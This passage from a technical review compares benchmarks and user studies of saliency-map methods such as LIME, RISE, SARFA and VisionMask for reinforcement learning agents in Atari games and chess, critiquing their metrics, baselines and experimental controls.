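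Q-values needed rescaling because the Ms. Pac-Man agent gave some states a value of about 1 and others about 50. Forcing every curve to start at 0 and end at 1 made the scores very erratic, because the agents sometimes gave the fully hidden frame a higher value than the real one, which turns the rescaled curve upside down. For example, if the hidden frame has a value of 6 and the real one 5, a value of 8 partway along the curve becomes −2. Huber and colleagues therefore divided each Q-value by the Q-value of the full frame and did not rescale the advantages.

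With this scaling, a straight rise from 0 to 1 has an area of 0.5, and maps with random scores got 0.51 to 0.56 on black frames in three of the four games. Some methods scored 3, 5 or even 7, so the partly restored frames must often have had higher Q-values than the full frame. One possible reason is that the pixels restored last lowered the Q-value. Suppose a Ms. Pac-Man frame has a Q-value of 5 and hiding a ghost raises it to 9. A map that ranks the ghost last might give the values 0, 6, 8, 9 and 5, for an area of about 1.3, while one that ranks it first might give 0, 1, 2, 4 and 5, for an area of about 0.5. The map that ranks the ghost last gets the higher score even though the ghost strongly affects the Q-value.

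That is correct for a map of what raises the Q-value, but unfair to a map of everything that affects the Q-value, such as the one from Noise Sensitivity, which squares the changes and so loses their sign. Scores above 1 also don't show how much more faithful one map is than another, because dividing by a small Q-value can produce a large ratio.

### Tuning 4,918 settings on ten states

To give each method a fair chance, Huber and colleagues tested 4,918 combinations of settings and, for each method, kept the best-scoring combination that took no more than about three seconds per map. Each score combined all four variants of the insertion test. Tuning on 1,000 states would have taken too long, so they looked for ten states that could represent the rest. They tried 22 sets of ten from Ms. Pac-Man and used each set to rank 28 versions of Occlusion Sensitivity. The rankings from the best set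 had a correlation of 0.95 to 0.96 with those from all 1,000 states. This correlation is somewhat optimistic because they chose the best of 22 sets, and it doesn't show that the same ten states are suitable for tuning LIME or RISE, or for the other games.

The three-second time limit affected some methods more than others. Occlusion Sensitivity took 10.9 seconds with single-pixel patches and 2.8 seconds with 2 × 2 patches, or roughly 1.6 milliseconds per run of the network, so the limit allowed about 1,900 masked frames. Occlusion Sensitivity could no longer use single-pixel patches, and its tuning score fell from 6.76 to 2.33. The score barely changed for LIME with SLIC (3.99 to 3.86) and fell a little for RISE (3.21 to 2.66). These scores are sums of standardised values, so they are safer to compare within a method than between methods.

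The chosen RISE setting used 1,000 masks, an 8 × 8 grid, p = 0.5 and raw Q-values. Each grid cell was visible in about 500 masks, with a standard deviation of about 16, or 3%. If the masked frames have Q-values around 50, this uneven coverage shifts a cell's score by about 1.6, as much as a real effect of 3.2 on the Q-value would. The exact figures differ because RISE smooths and shifts its masks. RISE may therefore have done worse in states with high Q-values than it would have with a baseline subtracted. The best RISE setting converted the Q-values to probabilities first, which removes their high baseline, but it used 3,000 masks and took 5.1 seconds.

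### Replacing the network's weights with random ones

Before comparing scores, Huber and colleagues checked whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. Following Adebayo and colleagues, they randomised the network layer by layer, starting with the output layer, and compared a new map with the original after each step.

Huber and colleagues used three measures of similarity. Rank correlation compares the ranking of the pixels, and structural similarity compares local patterns of light and dark. The third measure correlates histograms of oriented gradients, which record the directions of the edges in each small cell of a map. A map that has only changed sign still shows the same pattern, so they also compared the original with the negative of each new map and kept the higher similarity.

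Most methods passed. The exception was Noise Sensitivity, whose maps changed little when the output layer was randomised. LIME passed on rank correlation and structural similarity, but its edge records stayed very similar even for randomised networks. Huber and colleagues attribute this to the superpixels. LIME gives all pixels in a superpixel the same score, so its map has a sharp edge wherever two superpixels with different scores meet. The segmentation algorithm draws these borders from the frame alone, so they stay in place when the network's weights change. A LIME map of a Breakout frame would show edges around the same patches before and after randomisation, even if the ball's superpixel went from the highest score to the lowest. Comparing the superpixel scores directly would avoid this problem.

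The test can expose a method that ignores the network, but passing it is weak evidence of faithfulness. Two maps of pure noise had an average similarity below 0.04 on all three measures, so a method that returned random numbers would pass easily. For LIME and RISE, part of the change between two maps may come from new random masks. Measuring the similarity between two maps of the intact network, made with different masks, would show how much. Reusing the same masks instead makes RISE's two maps more alike, because both then have the same uneven coverage.

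### Scores on black frames and on noise

The main results are averages over 1,000 states. "Random" is a map with random scores, and the LIME column gives the lowest and highest results among the three versions.

| Game, output, starting frame | Occlusion | Noise Sens. | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, Q-value, black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.47 to 2.83 | 0.53 |
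| Ms. Pac-Man, Q-value, noise | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.46 to 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, advantage, black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.64 to 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, advantage, noise | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.44 to −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Breakout, Q-value, black | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 5.80 to 7.48 | 2.13 |
| Breakout, Q-value, noise | −0.72 | −1.01 | −3.19 | −0.97 | −0.98 to −0.48 | −2.21 |
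| Breakout, advantage, black | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.24 to 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Breakout, advantage, noise | −0.42 | −1.52 | −0.92 | 0.85 | −0.70 to −0.05 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite, Q-value, black | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 2.71 to 5.12 | 0.51 |
| Frostbite, Q-value, noise | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Frostbite, advantage, black | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 to 0.28 | 0.16 |
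| Frostbite, advantage, noise | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders, Q-value, black | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.02 to 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Space Invaders, Q-value, noise | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.80 | −0.39 | −1.12 to −0.81 | −1.10 |
| Space Invaders, advantage, black | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.24 to 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Space Invaders, advantage, noise | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.76 to 0.87 | 0.89 |

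No method did well everywhere. On black frames, LIME and RISE beat the random map on all eight measures. On noise, RISE beat it on six of the eight, while each version of LIME beat it on only two or three. LIME did best in Breakout, where one version led on three of the four measures.

For the advantage on noise, the random map beat every method in Frostbite and Space Invaders, but its margins over the best methods are too small to mean much. In Space Invaders the random map got 0.89 and the best LIME version 0.87, while the scores of individual states varied so widely that the standard error of each average is at least 0.11. It is probably larger, because neighbouring frames resemble each other and the 1,000 states are therefore not independent. Still, no method was clearly better than a random order in these two tests.

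Huber and colleagues suspected that the black patches caused Occlusion Sensitivity's poor results on noise, so they repeated the runs with grey patches. For the Q-value in Ms. Pac-Man, the score on black frames fell from 3.08 to 0.32 and the score on noise rose from 0.54 to 2.98. The random map scored 0.53 on black frames and 0.85 on noise. Each patch colour therefore scored far above the random map on one starting frame and below it on the other, even though the network, states and formula were the same. Frostbite showed the same reversal, but Breakout didn't.

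Empty space probably accounts for much of this. Covering a black corridor with black patches changes nothing, so the corridor gets no importance, like the tunnel in Breakout, and the test restores it late. This does no harm if the starting frame is black, because the corridor already looks right. If the starting frame is noise, the corridor stays noisy until late in the test, and the agent may be unable to see the maze. Grey patches give the corridors importance, so the test restores them early. That helps on a noisy frame but wastes steps on a black one. RISE also hides pixels with black but did fairly well on noise, perhaps because its smooth blobs include some of the empty space around each object.

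The matching also affects the comparison with random maps. When SARFA used blur instead of black, its advantage score on noise in Frostbite rose from 0.20, below the random map's 0.40, to 0.73. Occlusion Sensitivity reached 0.66 with grey patches. The benchmark has no grey or blurred version of LIME, so LIME's poor results on noise may be due to its black filling rather than its linear model.

Huber and colleagues conclude that none of these methods can identify, in general, which region mattered most for a decision. Black patches in Ms. Pac-Man show which objects' presence matters, either for the move or for the value of the state, depending on the output chosen. In the examples Huber and colleagues inspected, SARFA never marked the score display in Ms. Pac-Man, while the other methods often did. A player doesn't need the score to choose a direction, but the score is a good clue to how the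 game is going.

### VisionMask and its five measures

*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, first posted in November 2024) uses LIME and RISE as baselines for a new method, VisionMask. VisionMask trains a second network on recorded frames to return one map for each possible action, so it doesn't have to mask each new frame many times. The training has three goals: the agent should choose an action when it sees only what that action's map marks, it should have no preference when it sees only the rest of the frame, and the map should cover a small area. The training computes gradients through the agent, so someone who can only query a policy can use LIME or RISE but cannot train VisionMask.

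Zuo and colleagues tested six environments: Super Mario Bros, the Atari games Enduro, Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man, the 3D shooter VizDoom, and a simple highway simulation. They trained DQNs for VizDoom and the highway, while the agents for the other four environments were trained networks that output action probabilities. The remaining baselines were Greydanus and colleagues' method, SARFA, and Explainer, which trains a network to draw masks for image classifiers.

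They scored the maps on held-out frames with five measures:

- *Accuracy* is how often the agent chooses the same action when the map fades out the pixels it marks as unimportant.
- *Deletion* and *insertion* are the usual areas under the curve, here for the probability of the chosen action.
- *Sensitivity* is the largest change in the map, relative to the change in the frame, among slightly altered versions of the frame.
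- *Sparseness* is the Gini index of the map, which is 0 if all pixels are equally important and close to 100% if a few pixels have all the importance.

Each cell gives LIME, RISE and VisionMask in that order, in percent. Lower is better for deletion and sensitivity.

| Environment | Accuracy | Deletion | Insertion | Sensitivity | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 78.7 / 80.5 / 95.9 | 27.0 / 18.9 / 20.4 | 30.2 / 38.0 / 67.6 | 69.4 / 1.9 / 38.0 | 98.3 / 2.0 / 82.3 |
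| Enduro | 88.1 / 90.3 / 98.7 | 36.3 / 37.6 / 32.9 | 38.0 / 39.1 / 41.2 | 47.9 / 0.01 / 0.5 | 90.2 / 0.5 / 80.0 |
| Seaquest | 90.1 / 92.0 / 99.6 | 14.3 / 8.1 / 6.4 | 21.4 / 29.0 / 34.3 | 17.3 / 0.02 / 0.9 | 97.7 / 1.4 / 97.6 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 84.5 / 92.6 / 98.7 | 32.7 / 26.2 / 17.0 | 37.7 / 45.7 / 62.8 | 9.1 / 0.01 / 0.2 | 96.6 / 0.6 / 89.5 |
| VizDoom | 72.1 / 83.8 / 87.8 | 35.1 / 14.6 / 14.2 | 11.2 / 14.5 / 18.1 | 22.1 / 0.02 / 3.9 | 96.4 / 0.5 / 47.8 |
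| Highway | 77.8 / 82.5 / 98.1 | 20.0 / 20.0 / 19.8 | 23.6 / 22.1 / 25.8 | 52.7 / 0.05 / 1.1 | 80.5 / 0.6 / 84.8 |

VisionMask had the best accuracy and insertion scores in all six environments and the best deletion score in five. RISE scored better than LIME on accuracy in all six, on insertion in five and on deletion in four.

The highway and VizDoom results hardly separate the methods. The highway agent has five actions, so an even split would give each a probability of 20%. All six methods had deletion areas between 19.8% and 20.9%, and insertion areas between 22.1% and 25.8%. The agent is a DQN, and its Q-values probably differ so little that the softmax gives all five actions nearly equal probabilities whatever the frame shows. VizDoom has seven actions, so an even split would be 14.3%, and the three best deletion areas were 14.2%, 14.4% and 14.6%. A lead of a few tenths of a point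 means very little here. The advantage or the difference between two Q-values would have been a better output to track.

### Why RISE looked stable and LIME looked sparse

RISE's maps barely changed when the frame changed slightly, but they were almost uniform, with a sparseness of only about 0.5% to 2%. LIME's maps were the sparsest in every environment except the highway, and they were the most sensitive to small frame changes in all six environments.

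Zuo and colleagues attribute the low sensitivity of RISE to its use of the same kind of perturbation that created the altered frames. A simpler explanation is that its maps are nearly constant and so have little room to change. A map with the same value everywhere would have zero sensitivity but give no information about the policy. If so, the two results for RISE largely reflect the same fact, that its maps are nearly constant.

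RISE's low sparseness may come mostly from its zero point, which adds the same offset to every score. For the earlier example with the ball, paddle and scoreboard, we calculate a Gini index of 12% for RISE and 37.5% for equally weighted LIME, although both ranked the regions in the same order. Subtracting the lowest RISE score from all three raises its index to 37.5%. On a whole frame, where most pixels have little effect, the offset makes the map look even flatter. Zuo and colleagues observe that RISE's maps include almost all pixels, which may partly reflect the same offset. Deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels, so the offset doesn't affect them.

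LIME's high sensitivity probably comes from its map, which Zuo and colleagues describe as a binary mask that either includes or excludes each superpixel. A slight change to the frame can move a superpixel's border or remove the superpixel from the mask, and all its pixels then switch at once. This could happen even if the underlying weights barely changed. New random masks could add to the effect, and the sensitivity score doesn't separate their influence from that of the changed frame.

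### Does accuracy favour maps that keep everything?

A map that marks every pixel as fully important leaves the frame unchanged, so the agent always chooses the same action as it did on the original frame and the accuracy is 100%. Such a map would beat VisionMask in all six environments. Zuo and colleagues write that Explainer's masks tend to keep every pixel unless something limits their area, and they limit the area in their own training for the same reason.

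However, the published scores don't show that flatter maps did better. RISE had nearly uniform maps and accuracies of 80% to 93%, but LIME, with very sparse maps, was only about 2 points behind in three environments. In the highway simulation, SARFA's sparser maps reached 97.6%, compared with 82.5% for RISE. One reason may be that a uniform map with a value below 1 fades the entire frame towards the background colour, which can change the action even though no object has disappeared. Zuo and colleagues also varied the largest area that VisionMask's maps could cover in Super Mario Bros. At limits of 10%, 20% and 40%, accuracy was 95.9%, 94.5% and 95.8%, while sparseness fell from 79.0% to 48.1%. Accuracy was therefore about the same for narrow maps and much broader ones.

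The Gini index of an on/off map is one minus the share of pixels it keeps, so LIME's sparseness of 97.7% in Seaquest would mean that it kept 2.3% of the frame. Its accuracy was still 90.1%, meaning that the agent chose the same action that often. LIME may have found the pixels that matter to the agent's choice, or the agent may choose the same few actions almost regardless of the frame. Scoring an empty map would show which is closer to the truth, and scoring a random map of the same size would show how much LIME's choice of pixels adds, but the main comparison includes neither.

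The measure also suits VisionMask well, because choosing the same action from the masked frame is the first goal of its training. The tests fill in the background the same way as the training. If the LIME and RISE code kept its usual filling, those maps had the kind of mismatch that hurt Occlusion Sensitivity so much in the Atari benchmark. Zuo and colleagues tested on frames that were not used to train the second network, so memorisation alone doesn't explain VisionMask's result. But VisionMask came first on its own training goal, in a comparison run by its developers, so the margin needs an independent test before anyone treats it as a general advantage.

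### The replacement value and the 63 participants

Zuo and colleagues also varied the replacement value for VisionMask in Super Mario Bros:

| Replacement value | Accuracy | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background colour | 97.8 | 67.5 | 20.4 | 62.6 | 62.3 |
| Black | 95.9 | 51.7 | 16.8 | 54.4 | 28.5 |
| Mean colour | 97.6 | 54.5 | 18.2 | 92.6 | 45.5 |
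| Blur | 94.4 | 56.9 | 25.0 | 99.6 | 56.6 |

The background colour gave the best insertion score and black gave the best deletion score. Switching from the background colour to black lowered VisionMask's insertion score by 15.8 points, nearly as much as its 18.6-point lead over Explainer, the next-best method in that game. The replacement value is used in both the training and the tests, so a higher score in the table could reflect a better map or an easier test.

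Small differences in these tables deserve little weight. For Super Mario Bros, VisionMask's sparseness is 82.3% in the main comparison but 62.3% in the tables that vary its settings, and its sensitivity is 38.0% in the main comparison but 62.6% in those tables. Its insertion and deletion scores are nearly identical in both places.

Zuo and colleagues also tested VisionMask's maps by removing objects from individual frames. In one frame, Mario moved left and VisionMask highlighted a Piranha Plant. When they removed the plant, Mario jumped right instead. In another frame, removing a brick wall that VisionMask had highlighted changed the type of jump, while removing the ground behind Mario changed nothing. These edits test a map more directly than visual inspection does, and removing the ground is a useful control. But they are a handful of selected examples, and no one edited frames according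 to LIME's or RISE's maps for comparison.

Finally, 63 people each saw nine frames from three games, with the agent's action and VisionMask's map. They answered yes or no to whether the map was reasonable and matched their own understanding, and more than 89% found the maps helpful. Their answers measure the maps' plausibility, not their faithfulness. The participants saw no maps from LIME, RISE or any other method, so the study can't show that people prefer VisionMask's maps or learn more from them.

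### Conflicting rankings in Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout

Both benchmarks include Ms. Pac-Man but rank LIME and RISE in opposite orders. On black frames, Huber and colleagues found LIME well ahead, with Q-value scores of 2.47 to 2.83 against 1.01 for RISE. Zuo and colleagues found RISE ahead on accuracy, deletion and insertion. The two studies used different agents, outputs and replacement values. Superpixel size may also matter. Huber and colleagues tuned SLIC to 200 superpixels on an 84 × 84 frame, about 35 pixels each, while Zuo and colleagues report that LIME's superpixels were too large to isolate specific objects. One study's ranking of the two methods is therefore a poor guide to their ranking on another agent, even in the same game.

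Helmboldt's master's thesis, *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), tested LIME and RISE in Breakout by letting the agent play an entire game with the top-ranked pixels of every frame blacked out, then measuring the final score. This is a closed-loop test rather than a single-decision benchmark, but it belongs here because it compares the same methods on the same kind of agent. Helmboldt trained two DQNs, a weak one that scored 38 points on average and a strong one that scored 380. For each method, he recorded the share of pixels he had to black out before the score first fell to 5% of normal, which for the strong agent is about as good as random play.

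| Method | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| RISE | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Plain gradients | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| LIME with Quickshift | not reached by 10% | 1.4% |
| LIME with Felzenszwalb | 2.0% | 4.6% |

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network's layers to the pixels, did best because it removed the ball almost completely. RISE and LIME instead removed bricks and left the ball and paddle visible. A person could play on without those bricks, but the strong agent's score collapsed when RISE removed 1.4% of the pixels, about 99 per frame. Helmboldt concludes that the agents use the bricks as points of reference, and he recommends combining relevance propagation with RISE because the two find different things.

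Helmboldt's RISE maps explain the Q-value of the chosen action, so bricks could dominate a map merely by affecting the state-value, without affecting the actions' advantages. In that case, removing them would not change the agent's moves, and it would keep scoring. Its performance collapsed, so the altered frames did change its moves. The agent may normally use the bricks to choose where to go. But it may also have been reacting to the holes in the wall, which are unfamiliar and, because Helmboldt computed a new map at every step, could shift or flicker in ways that never occur in the game. Removing a random patch of bricks of the same size would help to tell these explanations apart, but the thesis reports no such run.

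Chance also affects the table. Helmboldt played one game for each deletion level, and the curves fluctuate considerably. With some deletions, the weak agent's score rose to twice its normal value. The first deletion level at which a noisy curve touches 5% is an unreliable summary, particularly for the weak agent, for which 5% is only about two points.

### No KernelSHAP in the benchmarks

KernelSHAP is missing from both main benchmarks and from the thesis. Helmboldt lists SHAP among the methods he left out, saying it could require a lot of computation because it forms all possible combinations of features. That is true of exact Shapley values but not of KernelSHAP, which uses a sample of the masks. A KernelSHAP map from 1,000 masked frames needs the same number of network runs as a LIME map from 1,000, so it would have fitted into the three seconds that Huber and colleagues allowed. Zuo and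 colleagues object that a different Shapley method for reinforcement learning requires knowledge of how the environment moves from one state to the next, but KernelSHAP doesn't require this to explain a single output.

Saulières's survey of papers up to 2024 notes that SHAP can help pick out the critical states for a summary of a policy. *ReShap* (2026) applies SHAP to agents in two Atari games and one physics simulation, and uses the results to build simpler policies that people can read. For Ms. Pac-Man, it reports the average size of each feature's SHAP value over recorded play. One of the agents took the same action throughout the recording, and its values were close to zero. Those values are correct if hiding features never changes the output, but such an agent can't be used to test whether SHAP ranks features correctly. *ReShap* also compares the simpler policies' scores with those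 of the original agents, which tests the new policies more than the SHAP values used to build them.

Other recent work describes the lack of testing as a general problem. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which tracks how an agent's saliency maps develop during training, says that researchers have used such maps mainly for exploration, with little systematic measurement. Maier and colleagues report that surveys of the field repeatedly list objective evaluation as an unmet need.

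These benchmarks provide only indirect evidence about KernelSHAP on image-based policies. The effects of black and grey filling should carry over to KernelSHAP, as should the problem of oversized superpixels. But LIME's scores can't replace KernelSHAP's, because the two methods can rank the same regions differently. A direct test would run KernelSHAP on the same frames, regions, replacement values and number of masks as LIME and RISE, and include random maps as a baseline.

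## Planted cues, altered games and human viewers

Some researchers have tested saliency maps by planting a cue in an agent's training and checking whether the maps revealed it, by changing objects inside a game, or by giving people maps along with questions that had right answers. These tests do not score the maps on pixel removal. Most of the studies used simpler masking methods that hide one spot or one object at a time, rather than LIME, KernelSHAP or RISE, so only some of their conclusions apply to those three.

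### Hints that give away the answer

Greydanus and colleagues gave agents a shortcut in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. They added hint pixels to the top of each frame, one for each action, and lit the pixel for the action that a strong expert agent was most likely to take. A new agent then learned to copy the expert from these frames, and it could do this by reading the hints and ignoring the game. A control agent learned from frames with random hints, so it had to watch the game. After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at least as well as a human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play.

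They then made maps by blurring the frame around every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 masked frames for an 80 × 80 image. In all three games, the maps differed clearly between the two kinds of agent, and the hint pixels stood out for the agents with useful hints. The random hints are a valuable control because a method that only marked small bright dots would have marked them for both kinds of agent.

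Even with planted hints, the right answer is only partly known. Training rewarded the use of the hints, but Greydanus and colleagues don't report testing whether scrambling them lowered the score, so it is unclear how heavily the agents relied on them. On some frames the maps also marked the ball, which could be a mistake or a second cue that the agent used. The hints were unusually easy to find because they stayed in one place, away from the game objects, and were enough to choose an action. A method that finds them might still miss a shortcut spread across the background.

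LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE should also be able to find such a cue, because hiding it changes the network's output. But the experiment doesn't show that they would find it with their usual settings. A superpixel could merge the dots with the background, as happened to the identification codes on scanned documents, and random masks add sampling noise that a fixed series of blurs doesn't have. If either the hints or the ball were enough for the agent, blurring one spot at a time would give each a score of zero. The three methods would have an advantage in that case, because their masks sometimes hide both.

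*Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a similar test with SHAP. An agent must pick up a ball of a given colour in a small grid world that may also contain a red box. The box stands next to the right ball, next to a wrong one, or is absent, so the rewards show whether the agent relies on it. Agents built from decision trees earned more than neural networks in all three arrangements, and the SHAP values also suggested that the tree-based agents relied on the features relevant to the task. The Atari experiment lacked such a check, because it did not measure how the planted cue affected reward. However, the agents in the grid world received a description of their surroundings instead of pixels, so the test did not involve masking an image.

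Greydanus and colleagues also asked 31 students to judge the two Breakout agents. The students answered questions after watching videos of both agents without maps, and again after watching the same videos with maps. The number who thought the control agent had the more robust strategy rose from 11 to 18. Without maps, 67.7% said that the agent with useful hints mainly used the ball, and the same percentage named the hint pixels once they had seen the maps. But everyone saw the maps second, so seeing the videos twice may explain part of the improvement.

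### Forty-six claims and three tests

Researchers usually don't plant a cue. They watch an agent alongside its map and infer what it has learned. In 2019, Atrey and colleagues examined how often researchers check these inferences. They surveyed 90 papers and collected 46 claims from 11 of them. All 46 treated the bright areas as what the agent focuses on, 40 used them to explain its behaviour, and only 3 came with a further test. In one test, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they put an extra pellet beside its usual path. The agent left the pellet uneaten and repeated its moves from training.

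Some claims can't be tested as worded, such as one that an agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Eight of the 46 claims come from Greydanus and colleagues, and none of the eight was tested further. One concerns a Pong agent that wins with a shot its opponent can't return. The map hardly marks the ball while the agent lines up this shot, and Greydanus and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent has overfitted to a predictable opponent. But the network has a memory, and they blurred only the current frame, so the agent may have been using the ball's position in earlier frames. Moving the ball in mid-flight would help tell these explanations apart.

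### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

Atrey and colleagues make a claim about a map testable by stating which objects the map marks, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should result. They applied this to a Breakout agent whose map was bright around a gap in the wall. They hypothesised that the agent had learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and therefore moved the paddle to send the ball there.

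The tests used ToyBox, a version of the Atari games that lets researchers edit the underlying state. If researchers move the bricks in that state, the game draws the new frame itself, which avoids the impossible images that masking can produce.

Atrey and colleagues moved the whole wall sideways by different distances. This kept the tunnel intact, so an agent that recognised tunnels should have produced a similar bright patch at the new position. Instead, the patch became weaker when the wall moved left and stronger when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left along with the bricks, but the original pattern didn't reappear.

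This result is evidence against the agent having a general concept of a tunnel, but it does not show that the original map was wrong. A policy may depend heavily on a gap in one place and hardly at all on the same gap elsewhere, so a faithful map should change when the gap moves. The test also measured the map's brightness rather than where the agent sent the ball, so it did not check the predicted behaviour. A correctly drawn frame can also be unfamiliar to the agent, because an agent that always tunnels on one side will rarely have seen a tunnel on the other.

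The lesson also applies to LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE, because they score regions of a single frame. No number of masks of that frame can show whether the policy would treat an object the same way in another position. The changes in brightness may differ, because they depend on the agent and the masking method.

### The score display and the enemies in Amidar

Amidar is a maze game where the player must avoid enemies. The maps often marked the score display as strongly as the player's figure, so Atrey and colleagues tested whether the agent used the score to guide its route. They reset the displayed score to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or counted it down from 3,000. They followed each version for 1,000 steps and averaged 50 runs. The changes reduced the agent's reward to different degrees, with clear drops for the resets and random numbers, but the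 display stayed about as bright on the maps as before.

The maps had therefore marked something that affected the agent's play, but their brightness did not distinguish the more harmful changes from the less harmful ones. For maps that mask whole objects, the correlation between change in reward and change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. Atrey and colleagues call all but one of these correlations insignificant, yet their table gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The p-values appear to treat the 1,000 steps as independent, but successive frames are not independent, so it is safer to rely on the small size of the correlations.

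Atrey and colleagues also tested the impression that enemies look brighter on the map as they approach the player. The object-masking maps showed no consistent relationship, with a positive correlation between brightness and distance for two enemies and a negative one for three, and moving the enemies made almost no difference. The blur maps showed all five enemies as slightly brighter when they were closer, with correlations of −0.19 to −0.32. But when the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation was statistically significant for only one, at −0.13. Nearby enemies were therefore brighter in ordinary play mostly for reasons other than distance itself.

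Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring ideas about an agent but cannot confirm them. They chose hypotheses that seemed unusual, interesting or popular, and tested them on one agent per game, so the results don't measure how often such claims are wrong.

### Matching and predicting moves in Ms. Pac-Man

*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people could connect a map with an agent's behaviour. The method finds each object in a frame by comparing it with stored pictures, paints over it with the background colour, and records the drop in the Q-value of the chosen action. The result is positive if the object raises that value and negative if the object lowers it.

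The 40 participants first watched five-second clips of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man and judged whether three map frames came from the clip. The frames did come from it in 10 of the 20 trials. In the other 10, they came from a clip where Ms. Pac-Man was in the same part of the maze but moved differently, so participants could not answer from her location alone. Participants were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second.

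The participants then predicted the agent's next move in ten new clips. After each clip, half of them saw three screenshots and the other half saw three map frames. The map group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, a difference that was not significant.

The results behind this average varied widely between clips. In one, Ms. Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. The agent went down, but 75% of the screenshot group predicted left, nearly all because of the cherry. In the map group, 60% correctly predicted down and cited the dark pellets on the map. The map group also did better on another clip, while the screenshot group did better on a third. The maps replaced the screenshots, so the map group couldn't clearly see the walls or tell what each object was. The study therefore can't show whether adding a map to a screenshot would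 help.

### How SARFA separates the chosen action from the others

Changes in raw Q-values can highlight objects that matter equally for every action, like the upper bricks in the Breakout example. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's queen and rook. A knight protects the bishop, so the knight is part of the tactic. White's queen is not, but removing it makes every move much worse, so a map of Q-value changes marks the queen as important. Removing one of the black pawns makes a different bishop move attractive without changing the value of the move Stockfish chose. A map that adds up the changes for all moves therefore marks that pawn too.

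SARFA first applies softmax to the Q-values, which cancels any drop in value shared by all actions. It then measures Δp, the drop in the chosen action's probability when a feature is removed.

To check whether the change mainly concerns other actions, SARFA leaves out the chosen action and converts the remaining Q-values to a second set of probabilities. It compares these before and after masking using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 if they are the same and grows as they move apart. The importance score S is the harmonic mean of Δp and K, where K = 1 / (1 + D):

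S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The score is low if either K or Δp is low. In the Breakout example, hiding the upper bricks doesn't change the probability of left, so Δp is 0 and the bricks score 0. Hiding the ball lowers that probability from 0.51 to 0.33, so Δp is 0.18. The probabilities of the other two actions change only from 0.57 and 0.43 to 0.50 each, so D is 0.01, K is 0.99 and the ball scores 0.30.

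The penalty for affecting other actions can be very weak. Suppose hiding another region raises the value of right from 4.1 to 5.4 and leaves left and stay unchanged. The whole change comes from an action the agent did not choose, yet D is only 0.19, K is 0.84 and S is again 0.30. With Δp this small, D would have to exceed 6 to halve the score.

It is also debatable whether a region should get a low score because it mainly changes how strongly the agent favors another action. If the agent would go right without the region, the region is part of the reason why the agent goes left *rather than right*. LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE can adopt the first part of SARFA by explaining the probability of the chosen action, but they would still count such regions.

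### Chess players who used maps as hints

Puri and colleagues gave 15 puzzles to 40 chess players with ratings between 1600 and 2000. The players saw each puzzle either without a map or with a map from one of three methods:

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Method of Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
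| Method of Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

The written account describes the method of Iyer and colleagues as marginally better than no map, but in these figures players solved fewer than half as many puzzles with it as with no map. The table gives no margins of error, so the exact size of the differences is uncertain.

Each map explained Stockfish's move, which was also the solution to the puzzle, so the study measured how well the maps worked as hints. A chess coach who knew nothing about Stockfish's calculations could circle the right pieces, and players would probably find the circles very helpful. People can prefer an unfaithful map for the same reason. A faithful map can also be unhelpful, and the two methods that reduced the number of solved puzzles may have measured changes in Stockfish's values correctly.

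Puri and colleagues also asked three experts, all rated above 2200, to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA matched the majority's choices better than the other two methods. This agreement is evidence of plausibility, like the approval of the 63 people who rated VisionMask's maps. It would be evidence of faithfulness only if Stockfish relied on the same pieces as the experts.

The chess results are weak evidence of how people would do with LIME or RISE maps. Removing a piece from a chessboard is a much cleaner change than blacking out part of a camera image, and a list of important pieces is easier to read than a heatmap made of superpixels or smooth blobs. As in chess, though, a map could make people perform worse than they would with no map, so a user study of any of these methods needs a group without maps.

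### What maps add to watching the agent

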